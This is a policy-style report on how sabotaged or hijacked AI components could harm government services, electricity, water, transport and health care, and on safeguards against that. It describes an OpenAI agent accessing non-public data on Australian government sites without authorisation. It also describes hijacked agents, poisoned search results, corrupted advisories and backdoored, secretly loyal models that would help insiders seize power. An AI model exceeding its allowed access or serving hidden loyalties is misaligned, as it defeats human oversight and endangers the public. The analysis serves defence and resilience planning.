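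A saboteur could also plant false material on the web. GenAI.mil's version of Gemini checks its answers against stored Google search results, and BGR reports that some service members worry about false material getting in this way. The saboteur would have to get a page into the results for the right question. According to Edwards, the Pentagon is also piloting agents for part of the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks. An agent that only fills in the forms adds little risk, but if reviewers came to rely on its judgement, someone who hijacked it could get unsafe software approved.

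Decisions about benefits, tax, borders and policing affect people more directly. Benefits offices use models to flag claims that may be fraudulent, and tax offices use them to choose whom to audit. Border guards and police use face recognition to compare people with passport photographs or lists of suspects. An official usually makes the formal decision, but the model determines which cases the official sees.

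### Corrupted records and wrongful refusals

A saboteur who controlled an AI agent with access to benefit records could change the bank details in a few thousand files. The benefits office might find out weeks later, when people complained that their money had not arrived. It could restore a backup only if it knew when the changes began. It would then lose the genuine updates staff had entered since.

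Wrong government decisions can continue for years. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government averaged people's yearly income over fortnights to calculate whether they had received too much welfare. The scheme, known as Robodebt, told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money when many did not. Officials defended it for years while people complained. In 2020, the government agreed to refund about A$720 million. Robodebt involved neither AI nor sabotage, but a saboteur could hope that officials would respond similarly to complaints about an AI model.

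Suppose a benefits office receives 2 million claims a year, and its screening model normally flags 3 percent of them, or 60,000, for an officer to check. A saboteur alters the model so that it wrongly flags another 1 percent of all claims, which creates 20,000 extra cases. If an officer can check 10 cases a day, the extra work takes 2,000 working days.

The harm depends on how much spare capacity the office has. An officer who works 220 days a year can check 2,200 cases, so 28 officers can check 61,600 and just keep up with the usual load. If 80,000 cases arrive in a year, the queue grows by 18,400, and a new case at the end of that year waits more than 15 weeks. If the office suspends payments during a check, honest claimants go without money for that long. If it keeps paying during the check, it loses more to fraud, but the attack then mostly wastes staff time.

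Anyone who watched the weekly totals would notice this attack quickly. The office receives about 38,000 claims a week, so the number of flags would rise from about 1,150 to about 1,540, while chance typically moves it by only about 30. Managers might still conclude that fraud was rising. A more careful saboteur could keep the total steady by making the model pass 20,000 suspicious claims and flag 20,000 honest ones. A smaller share of the flagged claims would then turn out to be fraudulent, so the office should track that share as well and have officers check a random sample of the claims the model passes.

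### Costa Rica, 2022

Costa Rica lost many of its administrative systems at once in 2022. In April, the ransomware group Conti attacked the finance ministry, which shut down its online tax and customs systems. The government refused to pay. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president, and later said the attacks had affected 27 public institutions. On 31 May, another ransomware group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals, and the fund switched off its digital patient records.

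Staff mostly fell back on paper. Customs officers cleared goods with paper forms while containers piled up, and doctors wrote their notes by hand. The finance ministry had also lost its payroll system, so it repeated earlier salary payments, and thousands of public employees received too little or nothing. The tax and customs systems returned in June, about two months after the first attack.

Conti wanted money, but it also urged Costa Ricans to protest and said it intended to overthrow the government. It may not have meant this seriously.

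AI played no known part in the damage, so the case is most useful as a test of fallbacks. Costa Rican customs officers could still decide for themselves which containers to open. If a model had made that choice for the previous ten years, fewer officers might have known how, and the two months of working on paper would have gone worse.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

One of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. Australia lost no service, but news of the breach travelled slowly. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia on 10 September, and the agency's security staff confirmed the weakness five days later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, according to documents reviewed by Information Age. Government staff also worried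 that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and raises an alarm if they misuse the internet, KBC reported. OpenAI was also searching its records back to November 2025 for other breaches, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar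 Australian case.

The government has set up a taskforce, is reviewing its own computer systems and is considering whether the breach broke Australian law. It is also considering whether to make companies report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government expects to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

Kwon pointed out that others might do deliberately what his company's agent had done by accident. Compulsory reporting would help with accidents like this one, but a saboteur won't report an attack, so the review of the government's own systems matters more for sabotage. The agent needed no password to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions. It had earlier failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where ordinary security may have been enough to stop it.

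### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI also has to consider what the supplier could do to it. American judges examined this question in 2026, after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

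Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, that new data from Anthropic could make the model worse, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic replied that it only delivers the model. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. It can change Claude only by training a replacement model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using.

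On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had offered no evidence against the company's technical account, backed away from the claim about backdoor access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger.

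The department had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would build in more refusals, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal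 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it.

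The two rulings are easier to reconcile if one separates a supplier's power over a deployed model from its power over the next one. On the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic could not alter a model once it was deployed. Nobody disputes that it decides what to build into a new model and can decline to supply one. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that Judge Lin underrated. This is a fair point about reliability. In 2025, the public health agency CDC found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But sabotage depends on the customer not knowing about it, and a customer who has agreed to a restriction in a contract can plan around it.

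Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, so testing protects the Pentagon less than it may seem to. This applies equally to AI from the companies that replaced Anthropic.

Civilian agencies suddenly lost access to Claude because of an order from their own government. The federal personnel office blocked access on the day Trump issued the order. Three days later, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that an agency should do before it needs a fallback. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out.

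### Hidden loyalties and the seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a far more extreme abuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Nobody can take over a state alone. Plotters need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep government offices running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. They argue that a small group would need fewer willing helpers if AI did the work of these soldiers and officials.

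Suppose, hypothetically, that a coup needs 100 people in key posts, and each has a 90 percent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is about 3 in 100,000. If AI that obeys the plotters replaces 90 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all cooperate is 35 percent. Real people watch what their colleagues do, so the chance that all 100 cooperate would be higher than this calculation suggests, but each replacement still removes someone who could refuse.

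A head of state might openly demand AI that obeys him personally. Davidson and his colleagues also describe a hidden route, in which a few people inside an AI company train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests, much as a model with a backdoor does. The company uses that model to help build later ones, and the loyalty passes to them. Ministries and armed forces then adopt the later models, which do nothing unusual until they control enough to act. The plotters might also keep the company's most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking or planning.

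One objection is that nobody has shown that a secretly loyal model is technically possible. The backdoors in published experiments made models write gibberish or issue a particular command. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise opportunities, judge when to act and keep its aim through several rounds of training, all without a mistake. Current experiments support little of the argument, though failures in today's models would not refute it, because it concerns future systems much more capable than those tested so far.

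Auditors might also find a model's hidden loyalty. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. When a government buys access to a closed model, its auditors can usually only talk to the model too, unless the contract gives them more access.

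Plotters at a company would also need their colleagues to stay silent. If 20 engineers knew and each had a 5 percent chance of telling someone, the chance that at least one would talk is about 64 percent. That safeguard weakens if AI takes over the engineers' work. A coup also needs force, and a platform used to write memos gives plotters no control over troops. Armies would have to give AI much more authority before hidden loyalties could enable the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

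The proposed remedies include outside audits, buying from several developers, and training government AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. The last could conflict with the appeals court's reading of "manipulate". A supplier that added such refusals without being asked might legally count as a supply-chain risk, so the government would have to request them openly. Buying from several developers is easier to justify because it also helps when one of them has an ordinary outage.

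### The five questions for government

The answers below are judgements about a typical national government.

| Question | Drafting and briefing | Screening of benefit claims | Border and police checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much authority does the AI have? | Informs, and sometimes recommends | Chooses which claims officials check | Recommends a match to an officer, or opens an automatic gate by itself |
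| How fast do its errors take effect? | Days or months, when someone acts on the document | Days, when a payment stops | Seconds |
| How many organisations share its supplier? | Thousands of offices may share a few models | Often one system serves the whole country | One national system, whose maker may also supply other countries |
| Can the service run without it? | Yes, more slowly | Yes, with random checks and more fraud | Yes, with longer queues |
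| How long does recovery take? | Hours for the tool, but perhaps months to find the decisions it influenced | Months, to recheck claims and repay people | Hours at a border, much longer for someone wrongly arrested |

Most governments should examine the screening of benefit claims first. A country usually has one office for each benefit, so one altered model can affect every claimant, whereas banks might buy fraud models from different suppliers. The people an altered model harms are often poor, and many can't wait 15 weeks for an appeal. Border and police checks take effect faster, but an officer can compare a face with a passport and disagree with the result.

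Each document written with an AI drafting tool adds little exposure, but 2 million people use such tools in a week on GenAI.mil alone. An office can limit its checks to the few memos that lead to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as buying a weapon or closing a hospital, and have someone read the original reports behind them.

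## Exposure in electricity, water, transport and health care

In electricity, water, transport and health care, a wrong AI output usually harms people only if a physical safeguard or a person monitoring the system also fails to stop it. A relay disconnects an overloaded power line, a full tank keeps the taps running after the pumps stop, and a nurse can see that a patient is getting worse. Operators judging their exposure need to know which of these safeguards would still work if the AI were wrong, and which rely on the same data as the AI.

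Public figures on AI in these services are much less complete than the Bank of England's survey of finance. The list of uses from CISA and its partners covers "established and potential" applications without separating them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches types of human oversight to infrastructure tasks. For example, it recommends letting AI act alone when a grid needs balancing within milliseconds, but requiring a person's approval before AI reconfigures a network after a failure. Operators may have given AI more or less authority than the paper recommends.

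### Electricity

Grid operators have long used statistical models, and more recently machine learning, to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Maintenance teams use similar models to spot failing equipment. In these routine uses, the AI provides information or recommendations, while operators and conventional scheduling software decide which power stations run. Language models are newer to control rooms. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot in which a language model would read outage reports.

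Protective relays act fastest, disconnecting a line within a fraction of a second when its current or voltage goes outside set limits. Most follow fixed rules and do not act on forecasts. They protect equipment, but customers may still lose power. Thapa and colleagues warn that if AI did this job, neighbouring protection systems could react to one another and make a disturbance worse.

### A corrupted document in the control room

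Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, describe a hypothetical case in which a tired grid operator follows unsafe switching advice from an AI assistant that relied on a corrupted source. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and supplier advisories, and any of these could be the corrupted source.

An action based on false information may change protection settings or the assumptions behind the day's schedule, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems without necessarily breaking anything at once. Other software may also reuse the false information while engineers are still looking for the cause.

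Suppose three identical lines carry 750 megawatts (MW) into a city, 250 MW each, and each can carry up to 400 MW. If one fails, the other two can supply the city by carrying 375 MW each. Now suppose a saboteur doctors an advisory so that an AI assistant recommends taking one line out of service for an urgent inspection on a hot evening. If the operators follow the advice, the city still has power and no harm is visible, but the safety margin is gone. If a second line then fails, the last one has to carry all 750 MW, so its relay disconnects it and the city loses power. The saboteur can wait for that second failure or cause it.

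Control rooms already run conventional software that regularly calculates what would happen if each line or power station failed next, and it would warn of 750 MW on a line rated for 400 MW. This defence fails if the software uses the same corrupted data as the assistant. If the attacker had also changed the line's rating to 800 MW in the company's database, the software would give no warning. An attacker could also mislead the software by using false data injection to forge the meter readings.

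### How much reserve a bad forecast uses up

A saboteur could also tamper with the demand forecast. If the operator expects demand of 40 gigawatts (GW) and it turns out 5 percent higher, the operator needs another 2 GW. With 1.5 GW of fast reserve (batteries and power stations that can raise their output within minutes), it would be 0.5 GW short and may have to cut customers off. With 3 GW of fast reserve, it could cover the error and have 1 GW left, but if a 1.2 GW power station failed in the same hour, it would be 0.2 GW short.

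Operators compare the forecast with actual demand all day, so an error that shows up early does less damage. If they see a 2 GW gap six hours ahead, they can start slower power stations. Fast reserve therefore matters most for errors that appear in the last hour, such as a forecast of clear skies over solar farms just before clouds arrive. Operators can also check the frequency of the alternating current, which falls across the whole grid when demand exceeds supply. This measurement is very hard to forge because anyone can take it at a wall socket.

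### Data centres that disconnect together

The growth of AI has also made electricity grids more exposed to their own customers. The data centres where companies train and run AI models use so much electricity that many of them disconnecting at once can cause problems for a grid, even if the grid company uses no AI itself.

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia that were using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a failed lightning arrestor, a device that protects a power line from surges. Automatic switches kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault cut local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent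 of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

Data centres have batteries that take over as soon as the voltage drops. Many return to the grid once the voltage recovers, but some have controls that count the drops. After a set number, typically three within a minute, these controls keep the data centre on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. In Virginia, the third drop came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

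When many customers suddenly disconnect, the grid has too much power. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level. But planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations and had not expected to lose this many customers at once.

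A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, the company that runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. A mechanical failure disabled a line in Northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected. That raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 percent of the demand on its grid. It restored the balance within nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the standard allows.

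Both events began with equipment faults, but sabotage could start the same sequence, because the data centres' controls respond to a change in voltage regardless of its cause. Similar settings at many sites create a common weakness, as a shared supplier would. AI's role is less clear, because NERC attributes the whole 2024 loss to data centres but does not separate AI from their other work.

### What NERC has required since

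So far, NERC has mostly required grid companies to report what they are doing. It surveyed them in 2025 and found that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC assessed roughly 33,000 MW of data-centre demand, and grid models could not predict how 77 percent of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

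In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious type of alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, which include collecting data centres' protection settings, testing new sites before they open, installing fault recorders and setting up direct lines of communication. Companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

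On 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. It also asked for a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The first standards will not specify how large a voltage drop a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting, although such disconnections are the problem Virginia has had. PJM expects NERC to cover this in 2027. In November, PJM submitted its own regional rules to FERC for approval, as The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports.

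The draft standards that passed NERC's final ballot in October apply to sites of 50 MW or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Thirty data centres of 40 MW each would fall below that threshold but together use 1,200 MW. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, wants any rules to allow for the limits of data centres' equipment and not to single out one industry. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

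### When networks depend on one another

A power station needs a communication network to receive instructions, and that network needs electricity. When much of Italy lost power in 2003, failures in the power and communication networks may have worsened each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) uses the blackout to introduce a mathematical model of such cascades.

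The model has two networks with the same number of nodes, and every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. If some power stations fail, their partners in the communication network fail too, which cuts other communication nodes off from the main body. Those nodes then fail, and so do the power stations that depend on them. This continues until the failures stop spreading or no working nodes are left.

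In the simplest case, both networks have randomly placed links, with an average of *k* per node. Write *p* for the share of nodes that survive the first failure and *P* for the share that still work at the end. In a single network,

*P* = *p* (1 − e^(−*kP*))

The part in brackets is the chance that a node is still connected to the main body. With two dependent networks, a node needs that connection in both, so the chance is squared:

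*P* = *p* (1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The table gives the results for an average of four links per node.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

Dependence between two networks makes little difference when the initial failure is small. But both networks collapse completely once about 39 percent of the nodes fail at the start, while just below that threshold 31 percent of the nodes would still work. A single network breaks up gradually and loses its main body only when 75 percent of its nodes fail. An operator who had seen two dependent networks survive several moderate failures could therefore badly misjudge how close they were to collapse.

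Real networks differ from the model in several ways. Few of their parts depend completely on one partner, because control centres have batteries and many substations keep working without instructions. Electricity also follows physical laws the model leaves out, so a failed line can overload another far away. People also intervene, for instance by cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

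These differences can reverse the result. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated power grids more realistically. In most of their cases, closer links between the grid and its communication network made the grid less vulnerable. They were harmful only in an extreme case, where a communication failure immediately caused a grid failure. This suggests that an AI model that helps operators balance the grid may do little harm when it fails, if they can still balance the grid without it.

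There is little evidence about how AI changes the spread of failures. Thapa and colleagues coded 226 sources by subject, with some sources counted under more than one. Only 23 dealt with spread between systems, while 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers and defenders. The review describes a possible chain in which a poisoned forecast leads to a bad schedule, relays disconnect lines, and several systems fail. Each step is plausible, but Thapa and colleagues call the evidence sparse, partly because such cascades are hard to observe. They also caution that their counts show what researchers have published on, which may have little to do with how often incidents happen.

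### Water

Water companies use models to find leaks, forecast demand and predict which pipes will burst. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe robots that crawl through pipes to inspect them. These systems provide information to repair crews. Some companies let software schedule their pumps within limits on tank levels, though much of this software uses conventional mathematics rather than AI. AI that sets chemical doses by itself seems to be rarer, and a careful operator would still treat it as a trial.

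Stored water is the main safeguard against a pumping error. If a town uses 10 million litres a day and its tank holds 5 million, the operators have about 12 hours to notice that the pumps have stopped. During a heatwave, a saboteur would have less time to act, because the tank would empty sooner and the operators would be watching it.

Equipment can also limit a wrong dose. Suppose water normally needs 1 milligram of chlorine per litre and the dosing pump can add at most 2. If a corrupted model sets the dose to 50, the water still gets only 2, well below the World Health Organization's guideline limit of 5. But the model could also set the dose too low, or to zero, and the pump's limit wouldn't prevent that. To detect an underdose, the company needs a separate chlorine sensor or a person who tests the water.

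A reported attack on the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021 shows how much these checks matter. Officials said that an intruder had raised the setting for lye, which controls acidity, to more than a hundred times its normal level. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. They said that the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers, and that other alarms would have gone off first. The FBI later said it could not confirm a break-in, so an employee may have made a mistake, but the safeguards would have protected customers in either case.

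Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people, and many have only a few staff, which makes it hard to sustain manual operation. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and sickness. A utility with three operators and six pumping stations might manage for a weekend by driving between sites, but not for a month. In July 2026, hackers forced some American utilities to operate manually for long periods, without using the utilities' AI.

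Small utilities may gain the most from AI that does an operator's work, but they have the fewest people to check it. If a utility with three operators replaces one of them with an AI pump scheduler, it loses a third of the staff who could run the pumps when the scheduler fails. One contractor may look after dozens of such utilities, and its engineers could not visit them all on the same day.

### Transport

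Railways routinely use cameras and learned models to help maintenance crews find worn track and failing wheels. AI helps predict flight delays and arrival times, but controllers still direct aircraft. Some cities let software adjust the timing of traffic lights by itself. AI has the most control in driverless taxis, where it chooses the car's speed and direction. These taxis are past the pilot stage in several American and Chinese cities, where they carry paying passengers, but most cities have none.

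Some of the best safeguards in transport are old. Railway interlocking, a set of fixed rules built into the signalling, prevents a dispatcher or a scheduling program from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. Many traffic lights have a separate monitor that switches them to flashing if crossing directions would both turn green. A saboteur who corrupted the scheduling software could therefore cause long delays much more easily than a collision.

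A driverless taxi has no separate safeguard built into the road, so its makers rely on several kinds of sensor, its ability to stop, and remote staff who can advise it. Stopping is usually safe for the passengers but can block the street, and remote help can fail when many vehicles need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions. Waymo said that the cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign but sometimes asked staff to confirm, and that so many asked at once that the answers were slow.

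Aircraft, ships and road vehicles also all use positioning signals from satellite systems such as GPS. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give a false position (spoofing). In 2024, Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month after interference made two of its flights turn back. Approaches to the airport relied on GPS, and Finnair resumed flights once the airport had another approach method.

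AI can make this weakness more or less serious, though it does not cause it. Many robots build a map from cameras and laser scanners as they move, and can use it to detect a false satellite position. But Sharma and Pursiainen warn that if such a robot mistakes one landmark for another, the errors in its map and estimated position can grow catastrophically. A learned model that uses ships' reported positions to predict their arrival times has no camera to check those positions against, so false positions would lead it to give the port false arrival times.

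Airports share computer systems as well as signals. In September 2025, ransomware disrupted check-in software from Collins Aerospace at several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Staff checked passengers in by hand, and Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. None of the airports' own AI systems is known to have played a part.

When computers fail, airports can check passengers in by hand, but this is slow. Suppose an airport has to check in 3,000 passengers an hour and can manage only 1,200 by hand. After five hours, 9,000 people are waiting. If the computers then come back and can handle 3,300 passengers an hour while 3,000 more arrive each hour, the queue takes 30 hours to clear. Airlines cancel flights to avoid a queue that lasts into the next day.

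### Health care

More is known about AI in health care because regulators approve many of the devices. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 that use AI, most of them for reading medical images, but its approvals do not show how many hospitals use them. In routine use, AI mostly gives staff information or recommendations, by marking a possible tumour, warning of an infection or drafting a doctor's notes. A few products do more than this, including the first system to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, which the agency authorised in 2018. Hospitals also use delivery robots and surgical robots, though surgical robots usually follow the surgeon's hand movements.

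Doctors and nurses are the main safeguard, and they already work with unreliable AI. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hundreds of American hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, but staff found many of them anyway. Secretly making the model slightly worse would probably have done little harm, as long as staff had not come to rely on it.

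The danger is greater when AI decides which cases people look at first. Suppose a hospital takes 10 scans an hour, has 120 waiting, and uses a model to put the urgent ones at the front. A radiologist reads a scan at the front within minutes and one at the back after 12 hours. If a saboteur made the model send scans showing bleeding in the brain to the back, the radiologist would still recognise the bleeding, but too late for some patients. A doctor who suspected bleeding could phone the radiologist, so the patients most at risk would be those with mild early symptoms.

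AI can also remove a second human check. In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. A trial reported by Lång and colleagues in 2023 used an AI's risk scores to assign most women's scans to a single radiologist, which cut the reading work by 44 percent without missing more cancers. That is a good reason to adopt the AI, but if someone lowered the scores of women with cancer, one radiologist instead of two would read their scans, and nobody might notice for a year or more.

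Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, give patients some protection by blocking any dose above a fixed limit. If the limit for a drug is 10 units an hour and a patient needs 2, the pump would block a false recommendation of 20 but allow one of 6, which is three times what the patient needs. A pharmacist who knows the patient might catch the error.

Hospitals can do a lot of their work with pen and paper. Nurses can write down temperatures and doctors can prescribe by hand, as they did in Ireland for weeks after ransomware hit the health service in 2021. Laboratories are harder to replace. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which tests blood for several large London hospitals, and the two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. The hospitals could not match patients' blood at the usual speed, so they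 gave more people type O negative, which is safe for nearly everyone. Only about 8 percent of Britain's population has that type, and the health service had to appeal for donors. One of the trusts later said the delays had contributed to at least one death.

Synnovis, a pathology provider, became a single point of failure for several hospitals for reasons unrelated to AI. A shared AI service could become another. If a service that read most of a region's scans failed, paper would be a poor substitute, and a hospital that had used AI to cut its number of radiologists would have too few people to read the scans and record the results.

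### The five questions for the four services

The answers below are judgements about typical operators. Those for water are the least certain because the smallest utilities may not use AI at all.

| Question | Electricity | Water | Transport | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much authority does the AI have? | Mostly informs or recommends | Mostly informs, but some pump schedulers act alone within limits | Mostly informs on railways and in aviation, but driverless taxis act alone | Mostly informs or recommends |
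| How fast do its errors take effect? | Minutes or hours for a bad forecast | Hours for pumping, less for a wrong dose | Seconds in a driverless taxi, weeks for worn track | Minutes for an urgent patient, a year or more for a missed tumour |
| How many organisations share its supplier? | Many grids buy from a few makers of control systems | Dozens of small utilities may share a contractor | Many airports can share one check-in system | Many hospitals share software and laboratories |
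| Can the service run without it? | Yes, with more reserve and higher costs | Yes, while there are enough staff | Yes, with fewer journeys | Yes, with fewer patients |
| How long does recovery take? | Minutes for a shortage, days after a large blackout | Hours for pumps, days to flush pipes | Hours for the computers, days for the backlog | Days for an alert system, months to recheck old scans |

A grid company should start by examining any AI assistant that its operators consult before they switch lines, because accepting one recommendation can use up a whole city's safety margin. A water company should start with chemical dosing, because a full tank doesn't protect customers from wrongly dosed water. In transport, the first thing to examine is often a component that competitors share, such as a check-in system. A hospital should look for places where AI decides that a person can skip or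 delay a check.

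## Limiting the damage and testing the safeguards

Once an organisation knows which AI components to worry about, it has seven main ways to reduce their exposure to sabotage. The table ranks these safeguards roughly by how much sabotage each prevents at a typical site. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody seems to have measured how they compare.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
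|---|---|---|
| 1. Do without AI where a simpler tool is good enough | Every attack through that AI | The savings or accuracy the AI would have brought |
| 2. Lower the AI's authority | Harmful actions that no person has approved | Staff time and slower responses |
| 3. Send data out of the control network, with no way back in | Intrusions into the plant through the AI or its supplier | Someone has to bring the AI's results back by hand |
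| 4. Enforce limits outside the model | Extreme or sudden commands | Slower reactions in a real emergency |
| 5. Check the origin of data and models | Swapped files and some poisoned data | Delayed updates and more record-keeping |
| 6. Keep a second supplier | Long outages when one supplier fails | A second contract, and staff who know both products |
| 7. Keep a practised fallback | Long outages from any cause | Practice shifts, and older equipment to maintain |

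The fallback comes last because it helps only once the AI has failed. Every organisation should still have one, because it also works against accidents and attacks that nobody foresaw. A small utility with little money could start at both ends of the table, by dropping any AI it doesn't need and practising how to run the service without the AI it keeps.

Most of the technical advice below comes from the December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners and from *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA published with four other American government bodies in April 2026. "Zero trust" means designing a network on the assumption that an attacker is already inside it, so that no user or device gets access just because of where it is connected. The April guide has no advice specific to AI, but its starting assumption suits AI because an organisation can't rule out a backdoor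 and may as well plan for one.

### Using less AI, with less authority

CISA and its partners advise operators to consider whether an established tool meets their needs before they turn to AI. They give a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 percent. If an ordinary vibration alarm would cut downtime by 20 percent, the company would have to decide whether the additional five percentage points justify AI's extra openings for sabotage. They might for a hospital's generator, but probably not for an office's.

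Working without AI is easiest before a company adopts it. A company that removes a model after five years has to find people who remember the old method, and may have scrapped the equipment that method required.

If the AI stays, the company can often limit what it is allowed to do. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" as the default for dangerous or irreversible actions, meaning that the AI gets narrow permissions, a person approves important steps, and operators can undo what it has done. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between approval, where the AI can't proceed until a person agrees, and supervision, where it acts while a person watches and can interrupt. Supervision is much weaker against sabotage because the supervisor has to notice the problem first, and an AI that controls equipment directly may do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

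Human approval of an AI system's actions is too slow for some grid balancing and takes up staff time everywhere else, so a company should require it only for actions that could do serious harm.

### Sending data out with no way back in

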